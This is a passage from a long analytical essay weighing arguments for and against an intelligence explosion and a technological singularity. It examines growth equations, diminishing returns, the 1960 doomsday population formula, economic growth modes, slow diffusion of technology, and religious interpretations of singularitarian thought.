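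The exponent also depends on the scale. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. In Hutter's example, a chess program's skill rises at a steady rate from 0 to perfect play at 1, so its skill at time t is t. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − skill) instead, the same program follows the curve for a = 2 and becomes infinitely intelligent at t = 1, even though it plays exactly as before. Hutter prefers the original scale, because a program that plays perfect chess is not infinitely better than one that almost does.

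Claims about explosive growth require a scale with equal units, as a thermometer has. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI. Going from 40% to 60% on a mathematics test does not make anyone 50% better at mathematics. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, but Lewis compares this index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 may not be the same size. Chalmers accepts that the argument for explosive growth works only for some scales, and asks for one that matches people's intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is.

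### Faster is not always smarter

An older argument for runaway growth is about speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines as intelligent as people eventually take over designing them. After two years, the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to four years. Chalmers calculates that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years. He adds that the laws of physics would stop the process at some point.

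Vinge's remark that a faster dog's mind would still be a dog's mind shows the weakness of treating speed as intelligence, and Walsh bases one of his objections on it. Hutter makes a subtler point by imagining a simulated society whose members and surroundings run on the same computer. If the computer becomes a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down, because everything in the simulation speeds up together. If only the inhabitants speed up, they can think longer about each thing they observe, which should improve their decisions. But they also receive less new information per hour of thought, which may limit how much they gain.

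Outside observers would have more trouble than the inhabitants, because even with recordings they would fall further and further behind. Hutter also notes that data compressed as tightly as possible looks like random noise, so an efficient society of machines might look like noise from outside. He doubts observers would still connect what they saw with intelligence. If he is right, speed alone could make a society impossible for outsiders to follow, even if its members were no more intelligent than people.

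### Easy improvements come first

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson objected that becoming more intelligent gets harder as intelligence increases. Schools teach the most useful ideas first, and each further year of study eventually adds less to what a student can produce. Factory workers improve quickly when they start a job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century but did not accelerate. Computers made engineers far more productive, but chips did not improve any faster, because designing them became harder too.

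Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in economic output from faster growth. If better minds make some calculations cheaper, output rises once and may then grow at its old rate again.

If returns diminish fast enough, a system can keep improving forever without exceeding a fixed level of intelligence. Walsh considers a system whose first improvement adds half of its original intelligence and whose later improvements each add half as much as the one before. Such a system never gets beyond twice its starting level. Chalmers mentions a case in which successive generations gain 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which compounds to a total gain of about 21%.

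Another objection, which Walsh considers among the strongest, is that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve how one learns such tasks. A program that gets better at recognising speech has not learned anything about designing learning programs. Walsh said in 2016 that people had used their own intelligence to make every improvement in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. The objection becomes weaker as AI systems become able to design AI, which is where Good's argument began. But high scores in other subjects are still poor evidence that a system can improve its successors.

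In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates have not justified the extreme growth they propose. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this starts out improbable and so needs strong evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are soon caught. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty to less than one. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but between 1971 and 2014 the output of each unit of research effort fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not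 help, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

The chip figures do not settle the matter in his favour, because falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. An eighteenfold rise in effort over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last, and human researchers had to supply it. Suppose instead that the researchers were programs running on the chips, and that every doubling in capacity doubled the amount of research they did. Effort would then grow much faster than difficulty, and each doubling would take little more than half as long as the one before.

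Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a better answer to this scenario. If machines make nine of ten equally long steps instantaneous, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, because the remaining step takes as long as before. Chip research depends on factories, electricity and experiments as well as on thought, and a delay in any of these could hold back everything else. By the same arithmetic, though, progress limited by one slow step may look modest for years and then speed up abruptly when somebody removes that step.

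He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. But the chess example depends heavily on the scale used to measure skill. Every 400 Elo points multiply the stronger side's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

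Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis only briefly. He expected a 10% gain in ability to lead to breakthroughs that would make the next gain larger than 10%. His example was Alan Turing, who he thought was only slightly more able than an average person. Yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

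The objection to the Turing example is sound, so Chalmers's thesis has little direct support. But Thorstad has shown only that the claim of an explosion needs better evidence, not that a must be below 1. General reasoning is unlikely to determine the exponent, because its value depends on what share of AI research machines can do and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

By late 2026 some direct evidence was available. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, issued with the model that month, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI. Both findings count against the view that an intelligence explosion was already under way. However, AI could still have sped up research considerably without doubling its pace, and Anthropic was assessing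 its own product.

Neither finding is strong evidence about the exponent in later years. In the equation's first three months, the level rises to 1.27 for a = 0.5, 1.28 for a = 1 and 1.33 for a = 2. With measures as rough as those available for AI, nobody could tell these curves apart, although the level eventually grows modestly for a = 0.5 and becomes infinite for a = 2. People who expect an explosion may therefore have to forecast it before their measurements can distinguish it from slower growth.

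### Does intelligence bring power over the world?

Max More, a philosopher and another of the 1998 critics, questioned the assumption that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached the human level. More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have studied the mind for a long time without making themselves much smarter. He argued that machines that only thought faster would have no better ideas about intelligence, and that teams of human researchers can already save time by dividing the work.

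The other assumption was that everything would change within hours, days or at most weeks of the first greater-than-human mind. In More's view, this idea came more naturally to computer scientists than to economists. A superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and expected the effect to depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else.

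Vinge answered that he still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also thought old infrastructure would delay the change less than in the past. He expected new technology to be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, even where they had spent enormous sums on what they already had. Mobile networks spread in roughly this way through countries with few telephone lines, but power stations, ports and courts are harder to replace.

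A slow surge would not refute Vinge's prediction claim. If companies and governments came to rely on superhuman advice over fifty years, anyone forecasting their decisions would still need some idea of what the advice would be. But More's picture does weaken one of Vinge's premises. If superintelligences have to bargain, raise money and obtain permits, human institutions continue to shape history, and economists and political scientists still have some basis for forecasts.

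The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Equipment fails, supplies run out, and people who feel left behind fight back. In the growth equation, such resistance might appear as a term that is negligible at first but grows faster than the rest:

dI/dt = I² − kI³

With k = 0.001, intelligence at first follows the explosive curve almost exactly. The resistance then catches up, and intelligence stops growing at 1/k, or 1,000 times its starting level. The resistive term prevents infinite growth but still allows a very large increase.

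Benford allowed that some minds might go beyond the horizon in their thinking, but he expected most of humanity to take no part and hardly notice. Minds that wanted physical power would have to deal with everyone else, who would control the energy and materials they needed. Vinge disagreed only with this last point, because he expected such minds to have their own infrastructure soon. If Benford was right, everyday life would stay fairly predictable, as it would if superhuman machines kept to Nielsen's separate niche.

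Ability also has no effect if nobody uses it. Nielsen, who doubted that superintelligent machines would try to dominate people, noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines decided against it. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent one, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

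A similar dispute continues about what automated research could build. In an essay summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho examine predictions that automated AI research will soon bring nanotechnology, swarms of solar collectors around the sun and spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light. They argue that such predictions often rest only on the growing ability of AI models, with no serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. They propose "exploratory engineering", in which forecasters state their assumptions about AI and then work out what the construction would require.

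Like Nielsen's appeal to physical limits, the method applies even to a world run by superhuman minds. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light has about 14 billion billion joules of kinetic energy, roughly 2% of the energy the world now uses in a year. A better engineer could waste less fuel and find cheaper sources of power, but could not reduce the kinetic energy of a probe of that mass at that speed. Anyone who predicts a thousand such probes must also predict an energy supply at least twenty times the world's present annual use.

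## Does history support the claim of a break?

Physics limits what superhuman minds could build, but it gives no reason to expect their arrival to be a break with the past. Vinge's reasons for expecting a break were mostly historical. He compared the Singularity to the appearance of humans among the animals and estimated its date by extending the trend in computer hardware.

### The rise of humans as a precedent

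In 1993 Vinge wrote that the world was on the edge of a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared, and again named the rise of humankind. In a 1995 interview with Kelly, excerpted by Elon University, he called this the closest analogy.

Vinge listed the printing press, agriculture, fire and the beginning of life as other possible precedents in his notes for the 2005 talk. The choice of precedent affects what one expects of the Singularity. The inventors of printing had the same kind of mind as the people who later lived with its effects, so someone could have explained those effects to them. Vinge preferred the rise of humankind because it brought a new kind of mind. That comparison is right only if superhuman minds will differ from ours in kind,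 so it can't be evidence that they will.

The rise of humans shows that a new kind of mind can change a planet. By one estimate, people and their livestock make up about 96% of mammals by weight. But it is weak evidence of how often a more intelligent animal has such an effect. Evolution has many times produced an animal more intelligent than any before it, and usually the world went on much as before. Some dolphins probably had the largest brains for their body size of any animal for millions of years, until our ancestors overtook them. Nothing like human history followed from this, though relative brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. People were also bound to find at least one great transition in their past, because without it nobody would be studying history.

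The precedent is a poor guide to how fast a transition would happen. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so people lived only by foraging for about 96% of that time. Vinge expected a transition of weeks or even hours, based on his separate argument that computers can run simulations much faster than brains. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of the "processors involved", meaning human brains. Finney replied that many things influence progress and that powerful computers might still make a difference. Hanson agreed, but did not think this showed that the difference would be large enough for Vinge's scenario.

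We can also learn almost nothing about failed predictions from the rise of humans, because no earlier animal had made predictions. To test whether a new kind of mind ruins forecasts, we would need forecasts made before it arrived. Suppose visitors with minds like ours had watched East Africa 300,000 years ago. They would have seen an animal that used fire, planned its hunts and taught its young. They might well have guessed that it would spread to other continents and kill many of the large animals there. They would hardly have guessed that it would invent mortgages or the papacy. Their forecast would have been right about some important things but would have left out most of the rest.

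Damien Sullivan suggested a different precedent in the same discussion. He thought a kind of superhuman intelligence already existed in the companies and markets of modern economies, which could make things too complicated for any one person to grasp. Language, money, writing and law had made these organisations possible. Vinge recalled in one of his posts that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had similarly remarked that this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. If so, people have lived through one and still make useful forecasts. But a company's decisions come from human minds and reach its staff in human language, so companies are weak evidence about minds that think in ways people can't follow.

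### A population curve that becomes infinite in 2026

Other arguments for a break rely on trends. The clearest warning about them comes from three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published a formula for world population in the journal *Science* in November 1960:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks toward zero and N grows without limit. That date is in mid-November 2026, and the researchers named Friday the 13th. They can't have meant the exact day very seriously, since their margin of error was five and a half years either way.

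Most animals compete for food and space, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. The researchers assumed that because people can communicate and work together, a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise roughly in proportion to the population. Total growth then rises roughly with the square of the population, which is the explosive case of the growth equation. Because the exponent 0.99 is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time half of the remaining time passes.

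The researchers fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and its typical error was about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the fatal date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with modern estimates of the actual population.

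| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The formula gives a population of roughly 1.7 trillion people for 7 October 2026, about five weeks before the date. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

For three decades the formula's values were too low. Umpleby's bibliography lists two follow-ups, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (*Science*, 1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the forecast and doomsday. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* says the population and the curve diverged around 2000. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1990 would have found thirty years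 of success, in addition to the two thousand years that the researchers had used to fit the formula.

Growth rates would have shown the formula failing earlier than population totals did. The formula implies a yearly rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen below 1% by 2026. By the 1980s it was well below the formula's rate, but the totals still looked consistent with the formula because the population had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s.

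*End of the world in 2026?* blames the formula's lack of any limit on resources. That is a real weakness, but population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food or other resources. Births fell from about five per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two by the 2020s. Sandberg described the reasons in 1998. Parents who expect their children to survive, and who will have a pension, need fewer children, and family planning and girls' education lower the number further. So some of the cooperation that kept more people alive also led them to want smaller families, but the formula included only its effect on survival.

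The 1960 researchers recommended families of just above two children, though they thought society would need a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to achieve this. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation as an illustration. The equation's failure is therefore mainly a warning against taking such curves literally.

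The old data did not fix the date firmly either. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve with its doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The stated margin of five and a half years depended on the formula being of the right kind, which was the most doubtful part. The researchers themselves mentioned that, extended backwards, the curve gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

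Vinge's argument didn't depend on a curve of this kind. In his 2005 notes, he cites a later paper that found a similar singularity in population and economic data, and says that it came upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction". The 1960 curve counts against dating a break by finding where a formula becomes infinite, but it has no bearing on what would happen if superhuman minds existed.

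### Choosing a trend

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Alexander Chislenko suspected that people find explosive trends because of which trends they choose to watch. He recalled that people first worried about the population explosion. When that slowed, they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. He found it natural that people always watch most closely "the parameters that are just about to peak". Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to the newest explosion, and people forgot what had excited them before.

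Suppose a hundred indicators all grow slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but at different times. At almost any date, at least one of them will be in its fastest phase. Someone who picks that one can make the present look exceptional even if it isn't.

Vinge agreed with the observation but thought hardware trends deserved attention anyway, because powerful computers are plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence in a way that a boy's height is not. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on that connection, since the curve can at most suggest when there will be enough hardware. Vinge used the curve this way in 1993, when he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He recalled the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave fixed dates so that nobody could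 accuse him of endlessly postponing the event.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in the same period. Nordmann, born in 1956, had watched men walk on the moon "with little to come of it", and thought he had mainly seen the growth of information technology.

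Vinge had the opposite impression. He wrote in 1993 that new ideas took decades to enter the general culture when he began writing, but now seemed to take about eighteen months. He added that he might be losing his imagination as he got older. Neither man's memory is good evidence about the pace of technology. A list of important inventions depends on who writes it, and the effects of recent ones are the hardest to judge. In 2008, for example, few people would have put the smartphone on such a list.

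Nordmann also discussed a common chart in which productivity hardly changes for thousands of years and then rises steeply after about 1750. He attributed the rise to the spread of capitalism, an economic system that depends on growth, and argued that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technical progress. The distinction is sound, but the chart still shows a break, whatever its cause. Economies began to grow much faster than before, and people in 1700 had not expected it.

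Nordmann's stronger objection is that enthusiasts applied the curve of Moore's law to biology and the study of the mind. Moore's law held partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to meet it, but no industry was following such a plan in these other fields. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this ignored how hard users had to concentrate and how little anyone knew about which brain processes go with which thoughts.

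The enthusiasts were wrong about the date, but their forecast looks better now than it did in 2008. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. Because the engineers recorded signals from the parts of the brain that control speech, it mattered much less that they still did not know how thought relates to the brain. An obstacle to one method does not always stop a trend, because engineers may find another.

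In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and other work, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepted that change had been speeding up, but argued that growth in nature follows S-shaped curves and that an apparent explosion is the first half of one. He had earlier collected the major turning points in the history of the universe and humanity from many lists, and Kurzweil used this collection as evidence of acceleration. Modis found that an S-curve fitted it about as well, with the fastest change occurring near the present, and he expected later turning points to come further apart.

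The two men could disagree about the same data because an S-curve of the usual logistic kind starts out almost exactly like an exponential. At 5% of its ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential it seemed to follow. If the data are uncertain by 7%, as the population figures were, nobody can reliably tell the curves apart until growth has reached about 7% of its ceiling, and until then the data can't show how high that ceiling is. The slowdown therefore becomes detectable late, when an exponential would need fewer than four more doublings to reach the ceiling.

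This limits what Modis can claim as well as what Kurzweil can. Without an independent reason to think the ceiling of an S-curve is near, it could be very high, which would allow almost any amount of growth before the curve levels off. New technologies may also start new S-curves as old ones level off. The 2005 Vinge notes describe hardware improvement this way, as a line lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. Modis's collection has another problem, because each compiler had to decide what counted as a turning point, and most people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones.

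### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson used economic history to argue that very large accelerations have happened before. He described the past as a series of long periods, each with a fairly steady growth rate. In his round figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years once industry was established. Growth became about 250 times faster with the change to farming and about 67 times faster again with the change to industry.

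If another change of similar size came, the economy would double every three to twelve weeks. Hanson thought that machines able to do most human work were the most plausible cause. Output in his model never becomes infinite, because growth within each mode is exponential. The model also gives little support to the argument that the economy will always grow at a few per cent a year because it has done so for as long as economists have measured it. A farmer in 1500 could have used several thousand years of experience to argue that growth would continue at its existing rate, but it later sped up with industry.

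But the model is based on only two past transitions, and the figures for foragers, which it needs for the first, come from rough guesses about how many people lived at a few widely separated dates. Economists still disagree about whether growth jumped between distinct modes or followed a single accelerating curve with some noise, and von Foerster's formula, a single curve, fits much of the same history well. The population data alone aren't enough to choose between a model that predicts a sudden jump at an unknown time and von Foerster's, which predicted an infinite population in 2026.

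The transitions also occurred without any new kind of mind, since farmers and factory owners had the same brains as foragers. So a great acceleration doesn't require superhuman intelligence, and finding one in the past doesn't support Vinge's claim about how such intelligence would affect forecasting. But the record does show that people are bad at foreseeing these changes, even when other humans cause them. Adam Smith and David Ricardo, two leading economists, wrote in Britain as steam power was spreading, and both expected growth to end eventually in a stationary state.

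### A wall or a fog

In his 1998 comment, Hanson wrote of such a change, "I see no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond." In his view the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", and new kinds of mind might make the fog somewhat thicker. Vinge's wall would hide everything beyond it, however close, while a forecaster looking into fog can still see things that are near or large enough.

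If change is fast enough, a gradual loss of predictability can look like a sudden break. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether an economy will double every 15 years or every 45. After 180 years, the first rate gives 12 doublings and the second gives 4, so the high forecast is 256 times the low one. If the doubling time is instead either one month or three months, the gap reaches the same size after a single year. The forecaster's ignorance is of the same kind in both cases, but faster growth makes the forecasts diverge 180 times sooner.

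Hanson's picture of a fog can therefore explain much of what Vinge described without any limit on understanding. The two pictures still differ, because more data and better models let people see a little further in a fog but do not help if the wall is a limit of the human mind. Vinge's mild unknowability claim falls between the two, since thicker fog is enough to make later progress "less understandable" than earlier progress.

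### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that history has always been unpredictable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

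Popper supported the second step by observing that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because if they knew it today, they would already have discovered it. Someone in 1850 who described in full how a transistor works would have invented the transistor. Popper thought the argument applied to any predictor that tries to predict its own future results, whether a scientist or a calculating machine.

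If he was right, the opaque wall Vinge described isn't unique to superhuman intelligence, and people have been unable to see past one ever since discoveries began to change how they live. A forecaster in 1900 could not have known about antibiotics or nuclear weapons, which shaped much of the following century.

Popper acknowledged that his argument doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction. People can often predict that somebody will find a vaccine without knowing how it will work. The argument also doesn't prevent a mind from predicting the discoveries of one that knows less, just as a teacher can predict what pupils will find in an experiment. A superhuman mind might therefore forecast human science rather well, even though people could not forecast its discoveries.

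Popper's argument also concerns only what people can know in advance. The transistor surprised the world, but engineers then explained it, and students now learn about it at school. Vinge's 1998 statement is about understanding as well as surprise. He compares Mark Twain, who could have followed an account of television, with a dog, which never could. Popper shows that people are always in Twain's position regarding future discoveries. Past surprises cannot settle whether superhuman minds would put people in the dog's position.

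### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on history to argue that AI will change society over decades and that people will remain in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the spread of those products through firms and public services. Fast progress in methods does not make the later stages equally fast. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, the law and ordinary caution delay adoption until a system has proved reliable.

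Electric power is their main example. American cities had power stations in the early 1880s, but by 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they took about twenty more years to reach half. The machines in a steam-powered factory stood around a central shaft, and owners gained little by replacing only the engine. To benefit much from electricity, they had to redesign the building and retrain the workers.

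Software can reach new users much faster than motors could. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates its effect. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. AI systems have become far more capable in the two years since, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

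Hanson had made a related point in 1998, in reply to Finney. Finney expected new ideas to come out of laboratories faster than society could absorb them, with some people rushing ahead while others hung back, a condition he called "social shear". Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way, and that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

Slow diffusion is good evidence against a transition of a hundred hours, as long as people decide what to adopt. It is weaker evidence that people can foresee where a technology will lead. Electricity spread slowly, yet nobody who watched the first power stations being built could have described the world that now depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples are also all technologies that people designed, bought and installed. Vinge expected superhuman minds to take over from people in driving progress,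 which no past technology has done. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent such a takeover, but the history of the electric motor is little evidence that people can keep control.

### Can there be a first case?

The historian and theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon studies the idea of unprecedented change in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019) and related articles. He argues that since the late eighteenth century, people in the West have mostly understood history as development, in which something that already exists, such as a nation or humanity, passes through stages that each grow out of the last. Since the Second World War, they have increasingly expected changes that do not fit this pattern, including nuclear war, climate collapse and the technological singularity. A posthuman mind, for example, would be a new subject with its own history rather than a later stage of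 humanity.

Simon describes what people have come to expect and doesn't claim that the singularity will happen. His distinction still shows a tension in Vinge's reasoning. The Singularity can't be truly without precedent if the rise of humans is a close precedent for it, and if that precedent is a good guide, then the past tells us something about what to expect. Vinge would have to argue that the two events are alike in some ways but not in others, and specify which ways.

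The fact that nothing of this kind has happened before should lower people's confidence that it will, but it doesn't settle the argument for the critics, because everything that has happened had a first time. How much it should lower confidence depends on what counts as a chance for the event to occur. The mathematician Laplace proposed a rule that if something has failed to happen in n trials, its probability on the next one is 1/(n + 2). If every year since our species appeared counts as a trial, the probability of superhuman intelligence next year is about 1 in 300,000. If only the 80 or so years since the first electronic computers count, it is about 1 in 82. Neither number deserves much trust, but the second is more than 3,000 times the first. The choice between them depends on whether computers have made superhuman intelligence possible, which is what the two sides disagree about.

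People can sometimes predict a first case from a theory of how it would work. Before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the physicists at Los Alamos expected the bomb to work because they had measured how uranium and plutonium split and had calculated what should follow. But their bets on the size of the explosion ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The bomb produced a little over 20,000. They were very uncertain about the size of the effect even with a well-tested theory, and nobody yet has a theory of superhuman minds that is nearly as good.

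## Why do critics call the idea grandiose or religious?

Nobody has a tested theory of superhuman minds, so people's expectations of them can depend heavily on their hopes and fears. Several of the 1998 critics suspected that this had happened with the Singularity. They complained that the idea repeats the form of religious prophecy, flatters those who hold it, and gives them an excuse to stop thinking.

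### Who carried the idea

The idea first spread among a small number of people, many of whom knew one another. Readers of science fiction met it in Vinge's stories of the 1980s. In the 1990s it spread through the Extropians, a group of mostly American enthusiasts for life extension, free markets and self-improvement through technology. Max More helped found the group, and Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky wrote to its mailing list. In 1991 an Extropian named Mark Potts defined a "singularitarian" as anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Others later used the word only for people who worked to bring one about.

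For the 1998 exchange, Hanson also invited eminent outsiders, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Marvin Minsky. None of the three contributed, and most contributors were novelists or regulars on the list. So the complaints about religion came mainly from people who liked the idea and wanted others to think about it more carefully.

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's annual conference, and Thiel invested in their new company, DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* before they helped found OpenAI in 2015. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings radically. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of their political thought, Bell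 and Taillandier (2024) describe artificial general intelligence as an old transhumanist ambition that leading AI companies now pursue.

Kurzweil's version had its own institution, Singularity University, which opened in 2009 on a NASA site in California with funding from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, according to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010). The school offered executives advice about the next five to ten years. Vinge's claim that the singularity makes the future unknowable was of little use for selling forecasts.

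### The form of prophecy

The novelist David Brin placed the Singularity in a long history of hopes for a higher state of being. People had sought this state through prayer, moral conduct and mental discipline. More recently, some had also sought it through knowledge and skill, a hope Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". Marxists and Freudians believed that applying their theories would make people happier. Eugenicists wanted to breed better human beings, and enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s promised energy too cheap to meter. Enthusiasm for nuclear power and eugenics was a poor guide to their results, since reactors produce electricity but not at that price, and eugenics led to forced sterilisation and murder.

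Brin still thought a singularity very likely, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." Weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly, he argued, that humanity would not survive without rapid growth in wisdom. That danger is a good reason to want such growth, but not evidence that it will happen.

More wrote that the Singularity joined technological excitement to "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", meaning the expectation that God will soon end the present age and begin a perfect one. He concluded that an idea with so much appeal needed critical examination, then questioned its assumptions about speed. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, blamed the word "singularity" for encouraging people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden jump, and proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked this name but noticed that it had religious associations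 too.

Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil in detail with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in *Apocalyptic AI*. He identified three main elements of that belief. Believers feel alienated in the present world, they long for God to establish a heavenly one, and they expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. Geraci found the same elements in the books, where the human body limits what people can learn and eventually dies, technology creates a better world inside computers, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines.

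The 2010 article compares these books with ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, a Jewish work written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. Geraci also surveyed robotics hobbyists, 30% of whom had read at least one book of this kind. The survey shows that the books were well known, but not that readers believed them. Its participants may not be typical, because he recruited many of them through a robotics website. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims.

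Geraci thinks that Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief produced these hopes, rather than merely resembling them. He supports this with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and where people tell different stories about what robots are for. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, offers a political explanation. She studied mainly American writing since the 1960s about freezing the dead, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and argues that these visions are best understood as attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War. Some writers put their faith in individual freedom, others in markets or in reasoning about everyone's long-term interests. Bell and Taillandier begin their history of modern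 transhumanism with two British socialists of the 1920s, J. B. S. Haldane and the Marxist J. D. Bernal. All of these influences may have contributed, and a resemblance alone cannot show which mattered most.

Geraci's comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil better than it fits Vinge. "Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling, and apocalyptic texts describe the coming world in detail, but Vinge said that people could not see it. He also did not promise that it would be good, and warned that the destruction of humanity might be a side effect. Geraci counts two articles in a 2008 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, one by Vinge and one by Hanson, as "advancing faith in the Singularity". Hanson had spent years criticising Vinge's version, and his own argument relied on past rates of economic growth, so readers can learn little about either man's reasoning from the label.

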